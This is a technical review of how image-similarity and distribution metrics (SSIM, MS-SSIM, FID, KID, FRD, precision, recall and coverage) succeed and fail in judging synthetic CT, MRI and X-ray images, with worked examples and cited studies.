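The exponents set how much each scale counts. If the score at the finest scale drops to 0.5 and the others stay at 1, MS-SSIM is $0.5^{0.0448}$, or 0.97. The same drop at the middle scale gives 0.81. MS-SSIM therefore mostly measures medium and large shapes, and generated images can lose nearly all their fine grain with little effect on the score. Average brightness affects the score only at the coarsest scale, with a small exponent.

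Five scales also require a large scan, because a 7-voxel window fits at the coarsest scale only if the original is at least 112 voxels along every side. For a CT with 80 thick slices, the program must pad the scan or use fewer scales. Either change makes the result differ from standard MS-SSIM, and the developer should report the change.

### Tests against a known original

Dohmen and colleagues tested the scores by deliberately damaging real images, an approach that Seyfarth and colleagues later applied to metrics for whole sets of scans. They took the middle slice from contrast-enhanced T1 scans of 100 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. They damaged the slices in 11 ways, each at five strengths, from barely visible to severe enough to make a slice useless for diagnosis. Six researchers had helped to match the strengths across the types of damage. They also trained a network to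 outline tumours and scored the overlap between its outlines on the damaged and undamaged slices from 0 to 1. The table gives the median scores for six types of damage.

| Fault | SSIM | MS-SSIM | Overlap of tumour outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Part of one half of the brain replaced by a mirror image of the other | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Small local deformations | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
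| Whole image moved sideways and up or down | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Random noise | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Same amount added to every voxel | 0.29 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

SSIM ranked the faults in nearly the reverse order of their clinical importance. Adding the same amount to every voxel has no medical meaning on MRI and didn't change the network's outlines, yet it lowered SSIM the most. Much of each slice was empty background with a value of exactly 0, where even a small offset sharply lowers the score. Mirroring usually added a second tumour or removed the only one, but SSIM stayed at 0.95.

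The experiment covered only one sequence and one body part in two dimensions, and the dataset's preparers had already removed the skull and set the background to 0, so the exact numbers would differ for a chest CT. The order of the faults should still carry over, because it follows largely from the formula.

Normalising each image before scoring removed the offset entirely, and Dohmen and colleagues recommend this step for MRI. On CT, it can hide an error. For example, if a generator makes every voxel 50 HU too bright, subtracting each scan's average removes the difference. CT scans should therefore keep their Hounsfield values.

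Rescaling can also create differences, because each scan is usually mapped to a range of 0 to 1 using its own minimum and maximum. In an invented example, two scans with values from 0 to 1,000 are identical except that one has a single stray voxel at 2,000. After rescaling, everything else in that scan is half as bright. A window of tissue with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first scan has an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.05 in the second, giving an SSIM of 0.65. Dohmen and colleagues saw this effect with random noise, which widens the range of values. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation instead produces negative values, which can make SSIM negative for tissues that differ only slightly.

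In *Five Pitfalls When Assessing Synthetic Medical Images with Reference Metrics*, Dohmen, Truong and colleagues (2024) added stripes, noise or a mirrored half to the slices, then blurred the damaged images. Blurring raised most scores, especially SSIM.

The liver example shows why. The flat patch scored 0.90 on the 2,000 HU scale. Suppose a better generator gives the patch realistic grain with the correct standard deviation of 20 HU. Grain is random, so it can't match the real grain voxel by voxel, and the covariance is about 0. The score is then 3,600/(400 + 400 + 3,600), or 0.82, which is lower than the flat patch's score. A second real CT of the same patient, taken a minute later, would also score about 0.82 there, so a synthetic scan that scores higher than a repeat scan is probably too smooth. A developer who keeps whichever version of a generator has the best SSIM will therefore tend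 to get over-smoothed scans, the fault that Kannan and colleagues warned about in ground-glass nodules. Measures of blur that need no reference image detected over-smoothing reliably in the larger experiment, so they are worth reporting alongside SSIM.

**Alignment.** Shifting the image by 1% of its width, or 2.4 pixels, clearly lowered nearly all the scores. Even the strongest local deformations had less effect. Patients move between scans, and MRI and CT scans come from different machines, so some misalignment is normal in image translation and is not caused by the generator. Evaluators usually warp one scan to fit the other before scoring. The score then depends partly on how good the fit is, and the warping can blur the image. A variant called complex-wavelet SSIM tolerates small shifts but overlooks small errors in position that might matter.

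Black background that is identical in both images scores a perfect 1, which raises the average. If a brain covers 40% of an image and scores 0.70, and the rest is identical background, the average is 0.88. In *Five Pitfalls*, Dohmen and colleagues progressively cropped slices that had one half mirrored, and the scores fell noticeably as the background disappeared. The SynthRAD organisers dealt with this by averaging only over windows centred inside the body outline.

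Cropping a scan to the body does not make average SSIM sensitive to small lesions. A chest CT of 512 × 512 × 256 voxels, each 0.7 × 0.7 × 1.25 mm, has about 67 million windows 11 voxels wide, and a lung nodule 10 mm across touches about 9,000 of them. If the generator erased the nodule and reproduced everything else perfectly, the average would drop by about 0.0001 even if every affected window fell from 1 to 0. If the body fills a third of the volume and the average covers only the body, the drop is at most 0.0004. The MS-SSIM of the winning SynthRAD2025 entries had a standard deviation of 0.025 to 0.05 between patients, so an average over the whole chest would not reveal the loss. In a cube 32 voxels wide around the nodule, the same 9,000 windows would make up more than a quarter of the total, so the score would fall noticeably, but the evaluator would need to know the nodule's location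 in advance.

Invented lesions remain a problem, as they can appear anywhere. Dohmen and colleagues conclude that no single score is enough. They recommend combining SSIM with three other similarity measures and, where possible, with a network that does the clinical task, such as outlining tumours.

### Whether similarity predicts the radiation dose

Radiotherapy gives a direct test of whether a high score means a useful scan, because planners calculate the dose from the synthetic CT. The SynthRAD organisers planned a treatment on each patient's real CT, then recalculated the dose from the same beams on the synthetic CT.

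Their main measure of agreement is the gamma pass rate. For each point in the synthetic-CT dose map, the program searches the real-CT dose map for the best match in both position and dose:

$$\gamma=\min\sqrt{\frac{d^2}{(2\text{ mm})^2}+\frac{(\Delta D)^2}{(2\%)^2}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two points and $\Delta D$ is the difference in dose. A point passes if $\gamma$ is at most 1, and the pass rate is the percentage of points that pass.

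SynthRAD2023 covered the brain and pelvis of 1,080 patients at three Dutch hospitals. The abstract of *Generating Synthetic Computed Tomography for Radiotherapy* (Huijben, Terpstra and colleagues, 2024) reports no significant correlation between image similarity and dose accuracy. But in the paper's results, SSIM had a moderate rank correlation with the pass rate, 0.45 for photon beams and 0.43 for proton beams, where 1 would mean that both measures put the cases in the same order. These correlations are far too weak for SSIM to replace a dose calculation.

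Two comparisons from the competition show that image similarity does not always predict dose accuracy. In the cone-beam task, the winning team had an average voxel error of 50 HU and the sixth-placed team 61 HU, but their photon pass rates were 99.5% and 99.6%. The organisers also made a test image by sorting the voxels of the real CT into five tissue types and giving each type one flat value. Fourteen teams beat it on image similarity in that task, but it had a higher photon pass rate than any of them. The dose depends mainly on the density of the tissue that the beam crosses, and the flat image had the right shapes and roughly the right densities. Its missing texture lowered its similarity but had little effect on the dose.

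SynthRAD2025 was larger, with 2,362 patients from five European centres, and covered the head and neck, chest and abdomen. The organisers replaced SSIM with MS-SSIM. For CT made from cone-beam CT, MS-SSIM had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the photon pass rate and 0.65 with the proton pass rate. For CT made from MRI, the links between similarity and dose were weaker. The average voxel error, for instance, had a correlation of about −0.5 with both pass rates. Rogowski and colleagues think CT may be easier to make from cone-beam CT because cone-beam scans differ less from CT than MRI scans do.

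Even the 0.80 correlation is inflated because it pools all teams, including weak ones that did badly on everything. A hospital choosing between good systems needs to know whether similarity scores still track dose within that group. In SynthRAD2023, the organisers found no significant difference in photon dose among the top 14 teams for MRI, although image similarity did separate teams at least seven places apart.

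A method can have a respectable MS-SSIM and still have a low pass rate, as the bottom of the 2025 MRI ranking shows. The last-placed team had an MS-SSIM of 0.83 and a photon pass rate of 82.5%, while the team just above it had a lower MS-SSIM, 0.79, but a photon pass rate of 93.8%. The organisers' baseline, which filled the whole body outline with water, had an MS-SSIM of 0.47 but a proton pass rate of 59.6%, higher than the last-placed team's 55.2%.

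Rogowski and colleagues also compared the dose to the tumour and to nearby organs, and report that this measure had almost no correlation with any other measure (0.18 at most). That is hard to reconcile with their team averages, in which the error in these doses grows steadily as MS-SSIM falls. The low correlation may come from how they pooled the cases, so it is weak evidence for or against a link between MS-SSIM and dose error.

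MS-SSIM had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.79 with the overlap between organ outlines drawn automatically on the synthetic and real scans, which is consistent with its formula giving most of the weight to medium and large shapes. If two generators have run on the same patients with the same settings, a clear gap in MS-SSIM is reasonable evidence that one of them reproduces the large anatomy better. Small gaps are weak evidence, as the top four teams for MRI were within 0.005 of one another and the fourth had the best organ outlines. Assessing dose accuracy still requires a dose calculation.

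### Measuring variety without a real counterpart

*Evaluating the Clinical Realism of Synthetic Chest X-Rays* (2020) points out that structural similarity is meant for matched pairs, and a generator does not reproduce any particular real image. Scoring a synthetic chest X-ray against a randomly chosen real one would mostly measure differences in anatomy between people, while using the most similar real one would give the highest score to a copy of a real image.

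Developers therefore turn the score around and compare the $n$ synthetic scans with each other:

$$\overline{\text{MS-SSIM}}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{MS-SSIM}(x_i,x_j)$$

A set of 1,000 scans has 499,500 pairs, so many teams average the similarity score over a random sample of them. If a GAN has collapsed and produces nearly the same chest every time, the average approaches 1. A lower average means that the scans differ more.

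How much synthetic scans should differ from one another depends on how much the real ones do. Mallardi and colleagues' real brain scans scored 0.74 and Van Puyvelde and colleagues' real chest CTs 0.41, and much of that gap probably comes from how the scans were prepared. Brain researchers usually align every head to a common template, as Danese and colleagues do for FlowLet, and often remove the skull, which leaves a large black area that is the same in every scan. Chests vary in size, position and how deeply the patient has breathed in.

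The synthetic CONFLUX chests scored 0.51, compared with 0.41 for the real ones, which suggests too little variety. If the whole gap came from one chest that the generator kept repeating, and all other pairs scored 0.41, that chest would have to make up about 41% of the set. Repetition on that scale would be easy to notice, so the excess more likely comes from the synthetic chests all being somewhat alike, or from scans that are smoother than real ones.

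Smoothness matters because noise counts as variety. The grain in two scans never matches, so more noise lowers the score even if the anatomy is the same. For two patches of uniform tissue on the 2,000 HU scale, the score at the finest scale is 0.82 with noise of 20 HU in both patches and 0.53 with 40 HU. The effect on MS-SSIM is smaller because the finest scale has a small exponent and blurring removes noise at the coarser scales, but in tests by Dohmen and colleagues added noise still lowered MS-SSIM from 1 to 0.92. A generator that smooths away the grain will therefore look less varied than it is, and one that adds too much will look more varied.

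Poor alignment also lowers MS-SSIM. The sideways shifts in those tests reduced the score between an image and its own copy to a median of 0.52. A generator that places the head a few millimetres off-centre each time would therefore get a better variety score than one that places it correctly. Misalignment, noise and distorted anatomy are all possible reasons why Mallardi and colleagues' synthetic brains scored only 0.58. A value below the real set's is as much a reason to look closer as a value above it, and researchers should not report it as extra variety without checking.

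With conditional generators, the score also depends on what the user requests. FlowLet takes a person's age as an input, and Danese and colleagues explain that public brain collections contain too few children and old people. If a team requests equal numbers of brains at every age from 5 to 90 and compares them with a real collection made up mostly of young adults, the synthetic set should score lower, because brains change with age. That could happen even if the generator produced only one standard brain for each year of life. The team should compare sets with the same mix of ages and diagnoses, and also compute the score within narrow age bands, where such a generator would score near 1.

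Danese and colleagues add a more general objection, that background dominates whole-volume scores such as MS-SSIM in brain imaging. Two sets of scans can have similar scores largely because of the black space in the images. Cropping both sets to the same box around the brain reduces this problem.

If the real and synthetic sets match in preparation, noise and mix of patients, a synthetic score well above the real one is good evidence that the generator repeats itself. An equal score rules out severe collapse but little else, because an average over all pairs barely changes when a small group of patients is missing. For example, the generator discussed earlier never produces emphysema, which one in twenty real patients has. If pairs that include such a patient score 0.36 and all other pairs score 0.41, the real average is 0.405 and the generator's is 0.41, a difference that could easily be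 chance.

Repeated scans are even harder to detect from the average pairwise score. If 100 of 1,000 synthetic scans are exact duplicates of 100 others, and unrelated scans score 0.5 on average, then 100 of the 499,500 pairs score 1 instead of 0.5, which raises the average by 0.0001. If the 100 extra scans were all copies of the same one, the average would rise by 0.005. A generator that memorised 1,000 training patients and reproduced each of them once would score the same as those patients' real scans, which is a perfect result by this measure. Finding such copies requires searching the training data, and researchers have built learned detectors such as DeepSSIM to do this.

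## Measuring the distance between real and synthetic sets

When synthetic scans have no real counterparts, developers compare the synthetic set as a whole with a set of real scans. The usual score is FID, and most alternatives change one of its steps.

### How FID works

First, a trained network, the feature extractor, turns each image into a list of numbers called features. The standard extractor is Inception-v3, which was trained to sort everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. The features are the 2,048 numbers per image from the layer just before its final classification layer.

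Next, the program summarises each set by the average of every feature, $\mu$, and by a covariance matrix, $\Sigma$. This is a table that records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. Finally, it computes

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_s\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_s-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_s)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $r$ stands for real, $s$ for synthetic, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal. The first part measures how far apart the averages are, and the second how much the spreads differ. If there were only one feature, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula would reduce to

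$$\text{FID}=(\mu_r-\mu_s)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_s)^2$$

In an invented example, the feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in real patients. One generator shifts the average by 0.3 and narrows the standard deviation to 0.8, so it scores 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.13. Now suppose that 5% of real patients have a disease, and that a second generator never produces it but reproduces all other patients perfectly. If the feature averages 3 in the patients with the disease, with the same standard deviation, including them raises the real average to 0.15 and the real standard deviation to 1.195. The second generator then scores 0.023 + 0.038, or 0.06. Its FID is lower, and therefore better, although the first generator's fault could be a harmless difference in contrast.

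Like the pooled statistics in the breast example, FID does not detect differences that leave the averages and covariances unchanged. If half of real patients have a feature value of −1 and half have 1, a generator whose values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gets a perfect FID of 0.

### Comparing scans in pairs: MMD and KID

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, skips the summary and compares scans in pairs. A function called a kernel, $k$, scores how similar two lists of features are. With $m$ real scans $x$ and $n$ synthetic scans $y$, the usual estimate is

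$$\text{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

The first term is the average similarity between two real scans, the second is the average between two synthetic scans, and the third is twice the average between a real and a synthetic scan. If these averages were 0.60, 0.66 and 0.55, the result would be 0.60 + 0.66 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.16. If both sets came from the same population, the result would be close to 0, and sometimes slightly negative by chance.

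The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) is this score computed on Inception features with the kernel $(x\cdot y/d+1)^3$, where $d$ is the number of features. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as an improvement on FID. The cubic kernel responds only to differences in averages, spreads and skewness, so KID also gives a perfect 0 in the example with two groups of patients. A Gaussian kernel, which falls from 1 towards 0 as two scans' features move apart, does detect that difference. With $k=\exp(-(x-y)^2)$, the score is 0.13.

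MMD is less sensitive than FID to missing rare groups. If a generator's only fault is leaving out a fraction $p$ of patients, MMD² equals $p^2$ times the MMD² between the missing patients and the rest. For a group of 5%, that factor is 1/400. In the example with the missing disease, the Gaussian kernel gives about 0.002, compared with 0.031 for the generator with the shift. The value for the missing disease is therefore about a sixteenth of the value for the shift, whereas with FID it was about half.

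### Hand-defined features

Individual network features are hard to interpret, so *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (Konz, Osuala and colleagues, 2024) replaces the network with 464 radiomic features, which are measurements defined by formula. Some describe brightness, such as the average value. Others describe texture, such as how often each pair of brightness values occurs side by side, or how long the runs of equal brightness are. The program repeats the measurements after filtering the image to separate broad shapes from fine detail. It then rescales each feature by its average and spread in the reference set, calculates the Fréchet distance and takes the logarithm. Because of the logarithm, a score of 4.07 means a distance 1.6 times as large as a score of 3.60.

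With this score, an evaluator can look up which features differ. When Konz and colleagues examined a model that converts spine MRI to CT, 37 features accounted for half of the total change, and the ones that changed most described texture. The score also stayed stable with as few as 10 images, probably because a small number of features dominate it. But like other whole-image scores, it barely changes when a small nodule is missing.

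To test whether FRD agrees with expert judgment, the researchers compared it with three experienced readers' ratings of 90 synthetic mammograms. FRD tended to be lower for groups of images that the readers found more realistic, with a correlation of about −0.65, while FID tended to be higher. However, the comparison has only six data points, one for each combination of dataset and viewing angle, and a correlation as strong as FRD's would arise by chance about one time in six.

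### Slices or whole volumes

Inception-v3 takes two-dimensional images, so evaluators must cut each scan into slices. A hundred chest CTs of 256 slices give 25,600 images, but from only 100 people. Nishankar and colleagues avoided this problem by taking one slice from each of 500 patients. When they picked real slices in file order instead, their two real sets came from different hospitals, and the score showed a difference between them. Scores based on slices from one direction also cannot show whether neighbouring slices fit together.

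Other evaluators use three-dimensional networks. For synthetic brain MRI, *Discovering Latent Graphs with GFlowNets for Diverse Conditional Image Generation* (2025) used one trained on 23 medical datasets. Each scan is then a single sample, but it usually has to be downsampled to fit the network. Seyfarth and colleagues used the medical network MedicalNet and reduced chest CTs from 512 × 512 × 256 voxels to 112 × 112 × 112. Each remaining voxel is about 3 mm wide, so a 6 mm nodule spans about two voxels. The team also normalised each scan, which largely hides a uniform error in Hounsfield units, as it does with SSIM.

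Their second extractor, CT-FM, keeps the Hounsfield scale and uses a finer 1.5 mm grid. But it covers only a 192 mm cube, while the scans are about 360 mm wide.

### How many scans

FID is too high, on average, when it is calculated from a limited number of scans. Random errors in the estimated covariances make two sets look different even if they come from the same population, and these errors add up over thousands of features. Suppose, hypothetically, that there are 2,048 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the generator is perfect. Even if the real averages and covariances are known exactly, the expected FID is about 21 with 50,000 synthetic scans and about 108 with 10,000. In practice, features are correlated, so the error is usually smaller. The estimate is especially poor when there are fewer scans than features. For example, 100 scans can vary in at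 most 99 of the 2,048 directions, so the estimated spread in every other direction is zero.

Nishankar and colleagues measured the effect on one brain MRI generator by drawing samples of different sizes.

| Images | Average FID | Average MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 169.5 | 0.073 |
| 50 | 132.6 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 112.0 | 0.075 |
| 200 | 88.2 | 0.072 |
| 500 | 67.3 | 0.073 |

A much weaker generator had an FID of 173.4 with 500 images, so a reader who saw only the FIDs could mistake the better generator, tested on 25 images, for the weaker one.

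MMD doesn't have this bias, but it varies more in small samples. In repeated draws of 100 images, the MMD score varied by 6.7% and FID by 3.6%. FID can therefore be steadier for comparing generators at one fixed, small sample size, while MMD is better for comparing results from samples of different sizes.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that the error in estimating FID can grow with d²/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of images. In the worst case, an accurate FID on Inception features would need millions of images. In some of their tests on photograph generators, the usual estimate was still noticeably too high with 300,000 images.

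Using the same number of scans for every generator does not fully solve the problem, because the size of the error also depends on the generator. In *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, Chong and Forsyth (2019) showed that the ranking of two GANs of identical design reversed as the number of images changed. They concluded that no comparison at a fixed sample size is reliable. That may be too strict for very large sets. In *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026), which also concerns generators of ordinary images, FIDs from 25,000 images were on average 0.66 higher than those from 50,000, but the ranking was identical. Few medical datasets are that large, though.

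Chong and Forsyth proposed a correction based on FID being roughly linear in 1/N, where N is the number of images. The evaluator computes FID at several sample sizes, fits a line, and extends it to 1/N = 0 to estimate the FID for infinitely many images. This works badly with small samples, where the relationship is no longer linear. In the table above, extending the line from the scores for 100 and 200 images gives an estimate of 64, while using those for 200 and 500 gives 53. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) reports a similar problem for small patient subgroups, where extending the line from 150 images closed only 36% of the gap to the value from the full subgroup.

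The real-real baseline is inflated in the same way, so its groups should be as large as the sets being compared. Woodland and colleagues divided each generator's distance by the distance between two random halves of the real data. On liver CT from 20 patients, their best generator scored 0.78, meaning its images measured closer to the real set than the two real halves did to each other. But five specialists called only 34% of its images real, compared with 70% of the real ones. The baseline was probably inflated because the halves were small.

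### Which feature extractor

A network trained on photographs may not respond to the features that matter in a scan, so many researchers have switched to extractors trained on medical images. To test whether this helps, Woodland and colleagues trained 16 GANs on two-dimensional images, four each on chest X-rays, liver CT, brain MRI and heart MRI. They then measured the Fréchet distance with 11 extractors, seven trained on ImageNet and four on RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images.

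Rankings from the ImageNet extractors matched the experts' better than those from the RadImageNet extractors. On chest X-rays, the ImageNet extractors put the four generators in the same order as three radiologists did. On liver CT, all seven gave the best score to the generator that specialists rated most realistic, whereas three of the four RadImageNet extractors gave it the worst. Woodland and colleagues suggest that networks trained to find disease focus on small areas and so are poor at assessing whole images.

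The evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. The abstract reports a significant correlation between expert ratings and one ImageNet extractor, SwAV, but the p-value was 0.064, above the study's threshold of 0.05. The tests with specialists were small. RadImageNet also contains no chest X-rays or MRI of the moving heart, which put its extractors at a disadvantage on two of the four datasets. The study does show that training an extractor on medical images doesn't guarantee a better score.

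Some later work has also found problems with medical extractors. In the mammogram comparison by Konz and colleagues, FID scores computed with RadImageNet differed from the readers' judgments even more than ordinary FID scores did. *Metrics that matter* (2025) notes that researchers have found scores from medical extractors unstable, and that the field has not agreed on which extractor to use.

Other results favour medical extractors. *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (2025) points out that Woodland and colleagues compared scores only with judgements of realism, not with how useful the images were. When Konz and colleagues compared translation models by task performance, scores based on RadImageNet features tracked it better than ordinary FID. For example, ordinary FID ranked a model first although its images had visibly lost the bones of the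 spine, a fault that showed up when RadImageNet features were used.

Nishankar and colleagues used RadioDINO, a network trained on the RadImageNet images without their labels. They scored each image by how far its features lay from the average for real images, then measured how well these scores separated real brain MRI from synthetic images. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, RadioDINO reached 0.82 and Inception-v3 reached 0.56. This suggests that how a network is trained may matter as much as the images it is trained on. However, the result comes from one dataset, and a network that separates real from synthetic images well may not rank generators as a radiologist would.

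Evaluators should therefore choose at least two extractors that were trained differently before they see any results, and report the distance from each. This matters even more now that developers have begun to train generators to lower the score directly, as in *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026), because a low distance on the extractor used in training is no longer independent evidence of quality.

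### Scores from different papers

The scale of the score depends on the feature extractor. Konz and colleagues scored a single spine CT generator at 103 with Inception-v3, 0.11 with RadImageNet features and 6.3 on FRD. Even scores with the same name may not be comparable. According to *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), software libraries shrink images in different ways before feature extraction, which alone can produce vastly different FIDs. FRD is new but has the same problem. Konz and colleagues report values from 6.3 to 71.3 for their unconditional generators, while Seyfarth and colleagues report roughly 2 to 4 for theirs, although both teams define the score as a logarithm of the distance.

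FID also depends on the reference set, so a fair comparison between generators requires one team to score them all with the same real scans, number of images, extractor and software. Published FIDs can't be used to choose between two products unless the developers did this or released enough synthetic scans for someone else to do it.

### What a low FID leaves out: 27 CT pipelines

Developers of latent diffusion models usually pick the autoencoder that restores real scans most accurately. Seyfarth and colleagues, at Heidelberg University, tested whether this produces the best generator. They trained 27 lung CT generators and 24 chest X-ray generators with the same protocol, each using a different autoencoder. The autoencoders differed mainly in whether they shrank each side of the image by a factor of 4, 8 or 16.

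For CT, reconstruction quality and FID favoured very different pipelines.

| | Best reconstruction | Lowest FID |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage per side | 4 | 16 |
| Average voxel error after encoding and decoding | 0.017 (1st of 27) | 0.043 (25th) |
| FID, MedicalNet features | 0.100 (22nd of 27) | 0.007 (1st) |
| Fréchet Radiomic Distance | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Synthetic scans flagged as possible copies, of 800 | 374 | 625 |

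The researchers suggest that a smaller latent is easier for the second network to learn, even though it holds less detail. Shrinking each side by 16 instead of 4 leaves 64 times fewer positions to fill. Their FID calculation may also have contributed, because they reduced the scans to 3 mm voxels before extracting features, which would have removed much of the fine detail that the stronger compression destroyed. The pipeline with the better reconstruction scored better on FRD, which they computed on a 2 mm grid.

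The mismatch was smaller for chest X-rays, where the autoencoder that reconstructed images best ranked third of 24 by FID. The CT ranks are also uncertain, because each pipeline was trained only once and the reference set had only 49 patients. With the 800 training scans as the reference instead, the order changed somewhat (a rank correlation of 0.82), but the top three pipelines were the same. Average FID improved steadily as compression increased, from above 0.11 at the weakest setting to 0.03 at the strongest, so the pattern doesn't depend on one lucky result.

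The ranking also depended on the second network. When the researchers replaced it with a transformer, another type of network, the FID of the pipeline with the best reconstruction dropped from 0.100 to 0.021, and the preferred shrinkage changed from 16 to 8. An autoencoder therefore has to be judged together with the generator that will use it. The ranking changed with the feature extractor too. Over the 24 X-ray pipelines, FIDs from RadImageNet and Inception-v3 features had a rank correlation of only 0.45, and the best pipeline was different for each extractor. In the researchers' separate test on deliberately damaged scans, neither extractor was better at detecting every fault.

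Seyfarth and colleagues then checked whether synthetic CTs with a low FID also had realistic anatomy. They used a program to outline the lungs, heart and aorta in real and synthetic CTs, and compared the distributions of organ volumes. FID explained between 0.1% and 12% of the differences between pipelines, depending on the organ. They also scored each scan for 18 abnormalities, using a network that links CT scans to text. The pipeline with the best reconstruction matched the real scores more closely for 12 abnormalities, and the pipeline with the lowest FID was closer for the other six.

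The pipeline with the lowest FID also had far more suspected copies. A near-copy of a patient's scan has realistic features, so copying does not raise FID and can lower it. Among X-ray pipelines, the detector flagged 672 of 5,000 synthetic images from the one with the lowest FID and 369 from the one with the best reconstruction. Some flags are false alarms, and the counts don't prove that lowering FID causes copying. But in both cases, choosing by FID alone would have selected the pipeline with more flagged images.

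## Measuring how much of the real variety is covered

FID combines realism and variety in one number. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, compared versions of a face generator and found two with almost the same FID. One made good faces with limited variety, while nearly all the faces from the other were visibly broken. Average pairwise MS-SSIM cannot show whether synthetic scans differ in the ways that patients do. Scores based on nearest neighbours can measure realism and variety separately.

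### How the nearest-neighbour scores work

Kynkäänniemi's team uses the same network to turn every real and generated image into features. Each image gets a ball whose radius is the distance to its k-th closest other image in the same set, so balls are smaller where images are closer together. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one real image's ball. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one generated image's ball. The team used 50,000 images of each kind and k = 3, and found that a larger k raises both scores.

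Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, added two scores that use only the balls around real images. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one generated image. Density is the average number of real balls that a generated image falls into, divided by k. For $N$ real scans $x_i$, $M$ synthetic scans $y_j$ and radius $r_k$, the formulas are

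$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\min_j\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert\le r_k(x_i)\right]\qquad \text{density}=\frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert\le r_k(x_i)\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

In an invented example, each scan has a single feature. The real scans are at 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and 11, and the last two are from patients with a rare disease. The generated scans are at 1.5, 2.2, 2.5, 3.1, 3.4 and 3.9. With k = 1, every real scan has a radius of 1, so the real balls span 0 to 5 and 9 to 12. All six generated scans fall between 0 and 5, so precision is 100%. Four of the six real balls contain a generated scan, so coverage is 67%. The generated scans have radii of 0.3 to 0.7, and their balls contain the real scans at 1, 2, 3 and 4 but not those at 10 and 11, so recall is also 67%.

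Suppose the generator produces a meaningless scan at 20 instead of the one at 3.9. Its nearest neighbour is at 3.4, so its ball has a radius of 16.6 and extends from 3.4 to 36.6. The ball contains the real scans at 10 and 11, so recall rises to 100% although no generated scan resembles them. Coverage stays at 67% because the real balls have not changed.

| | Original generated set | After replacing 3.9 with 20 |
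|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 83% |
| Density | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Recall | 67% | 100% |
| Coverage | 67% | 67% |

The same thing happens with real generators. When Naeem's team added distorted outputs to sets of generated faces and bedrooms, recall rose by more than 11% and 15%, while coverage rose by less than 2%. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes an extreme case with k = 1, in which a generator outputs only the two training images that lie farthest apart. Precision is 100% because both outputs are training images. Each one's radius is the distance between them, the largest in the training set, so their balls contain every training image and recall is very likely to be 100% too.

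### What else changes coverage

A perfect generator does not score 100% on coverage. Naeem's team proved that if the real and synthetic scans come from the same population, the expected value is

$$1-\frac{(N-1)(N-2)\cdots(N-k)}{(M+N-1)(M+N-2)\cdots(M+N-k)}$$

When the real and synthetic populations match, expected coverage for large sets of equal size is close to $1-1/2^k$, which is 97% at k = 5, the value they recommend, but only 50% at k = 1. For two sets of six scans with k = 1, it is 55%. The 67% in the invented example is therefore higher than the score expected from a perfect generator, even though this generator missed the rare disease. Expected density is exactly 1 for matching populations, and a density of 2.0 means that the synthetic scans cluster where real ones are crowded.

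The formula also shows that a developer can raise coverage just by generating more scans. With 500 real scans, k = 5 and 5,000 synthetic scans, expected coverage is almost exactly 100%. Even if 4,500 of the synthetic scans were noise, the other 500 could still reach 97%. With the same k, 500 perfect synthetic scans would cover only 67% of 2,000 real ones. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same set sizes and k, and the real-real baseline should use those settings too.

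Even with equal set sizes, one synthetic scan can cover several real ones. Suppose the generated values in the invented example are 1.5, 3.5, 10.5, 20, 21 and 22. Each of the first three falls inside two real balls, so coverage is 100% and density is a seemingly ideal 1.0, although half the synthetic scans are unrealistic. *CADMA* (2026) proposes a stricter count, in which each synthetic scan can cover only one real scan. The method pairs as many real and synthetic scans as possible, and the score is the share of real scans with a partner, which is 50% in this example.

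Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, count how many synthetic scans lie in the ball around each real scan, up to a maximum of k. They then rescale the score so that 0.7 corresponds to a set with 70% good scans and 30% bad ones. *CADMA* compares this score and one-to-one matching with the older recall and coverage scores, using simulated data and small photographs for which the right answer was known. Recall and coverage were wrong by 0.21 on average, Salvy's version by 0.035 and one-to-one matching by 0.027. The gap between the two newer scores is too small to justify preferring one, particularly as the comparison didn't test either on scans.

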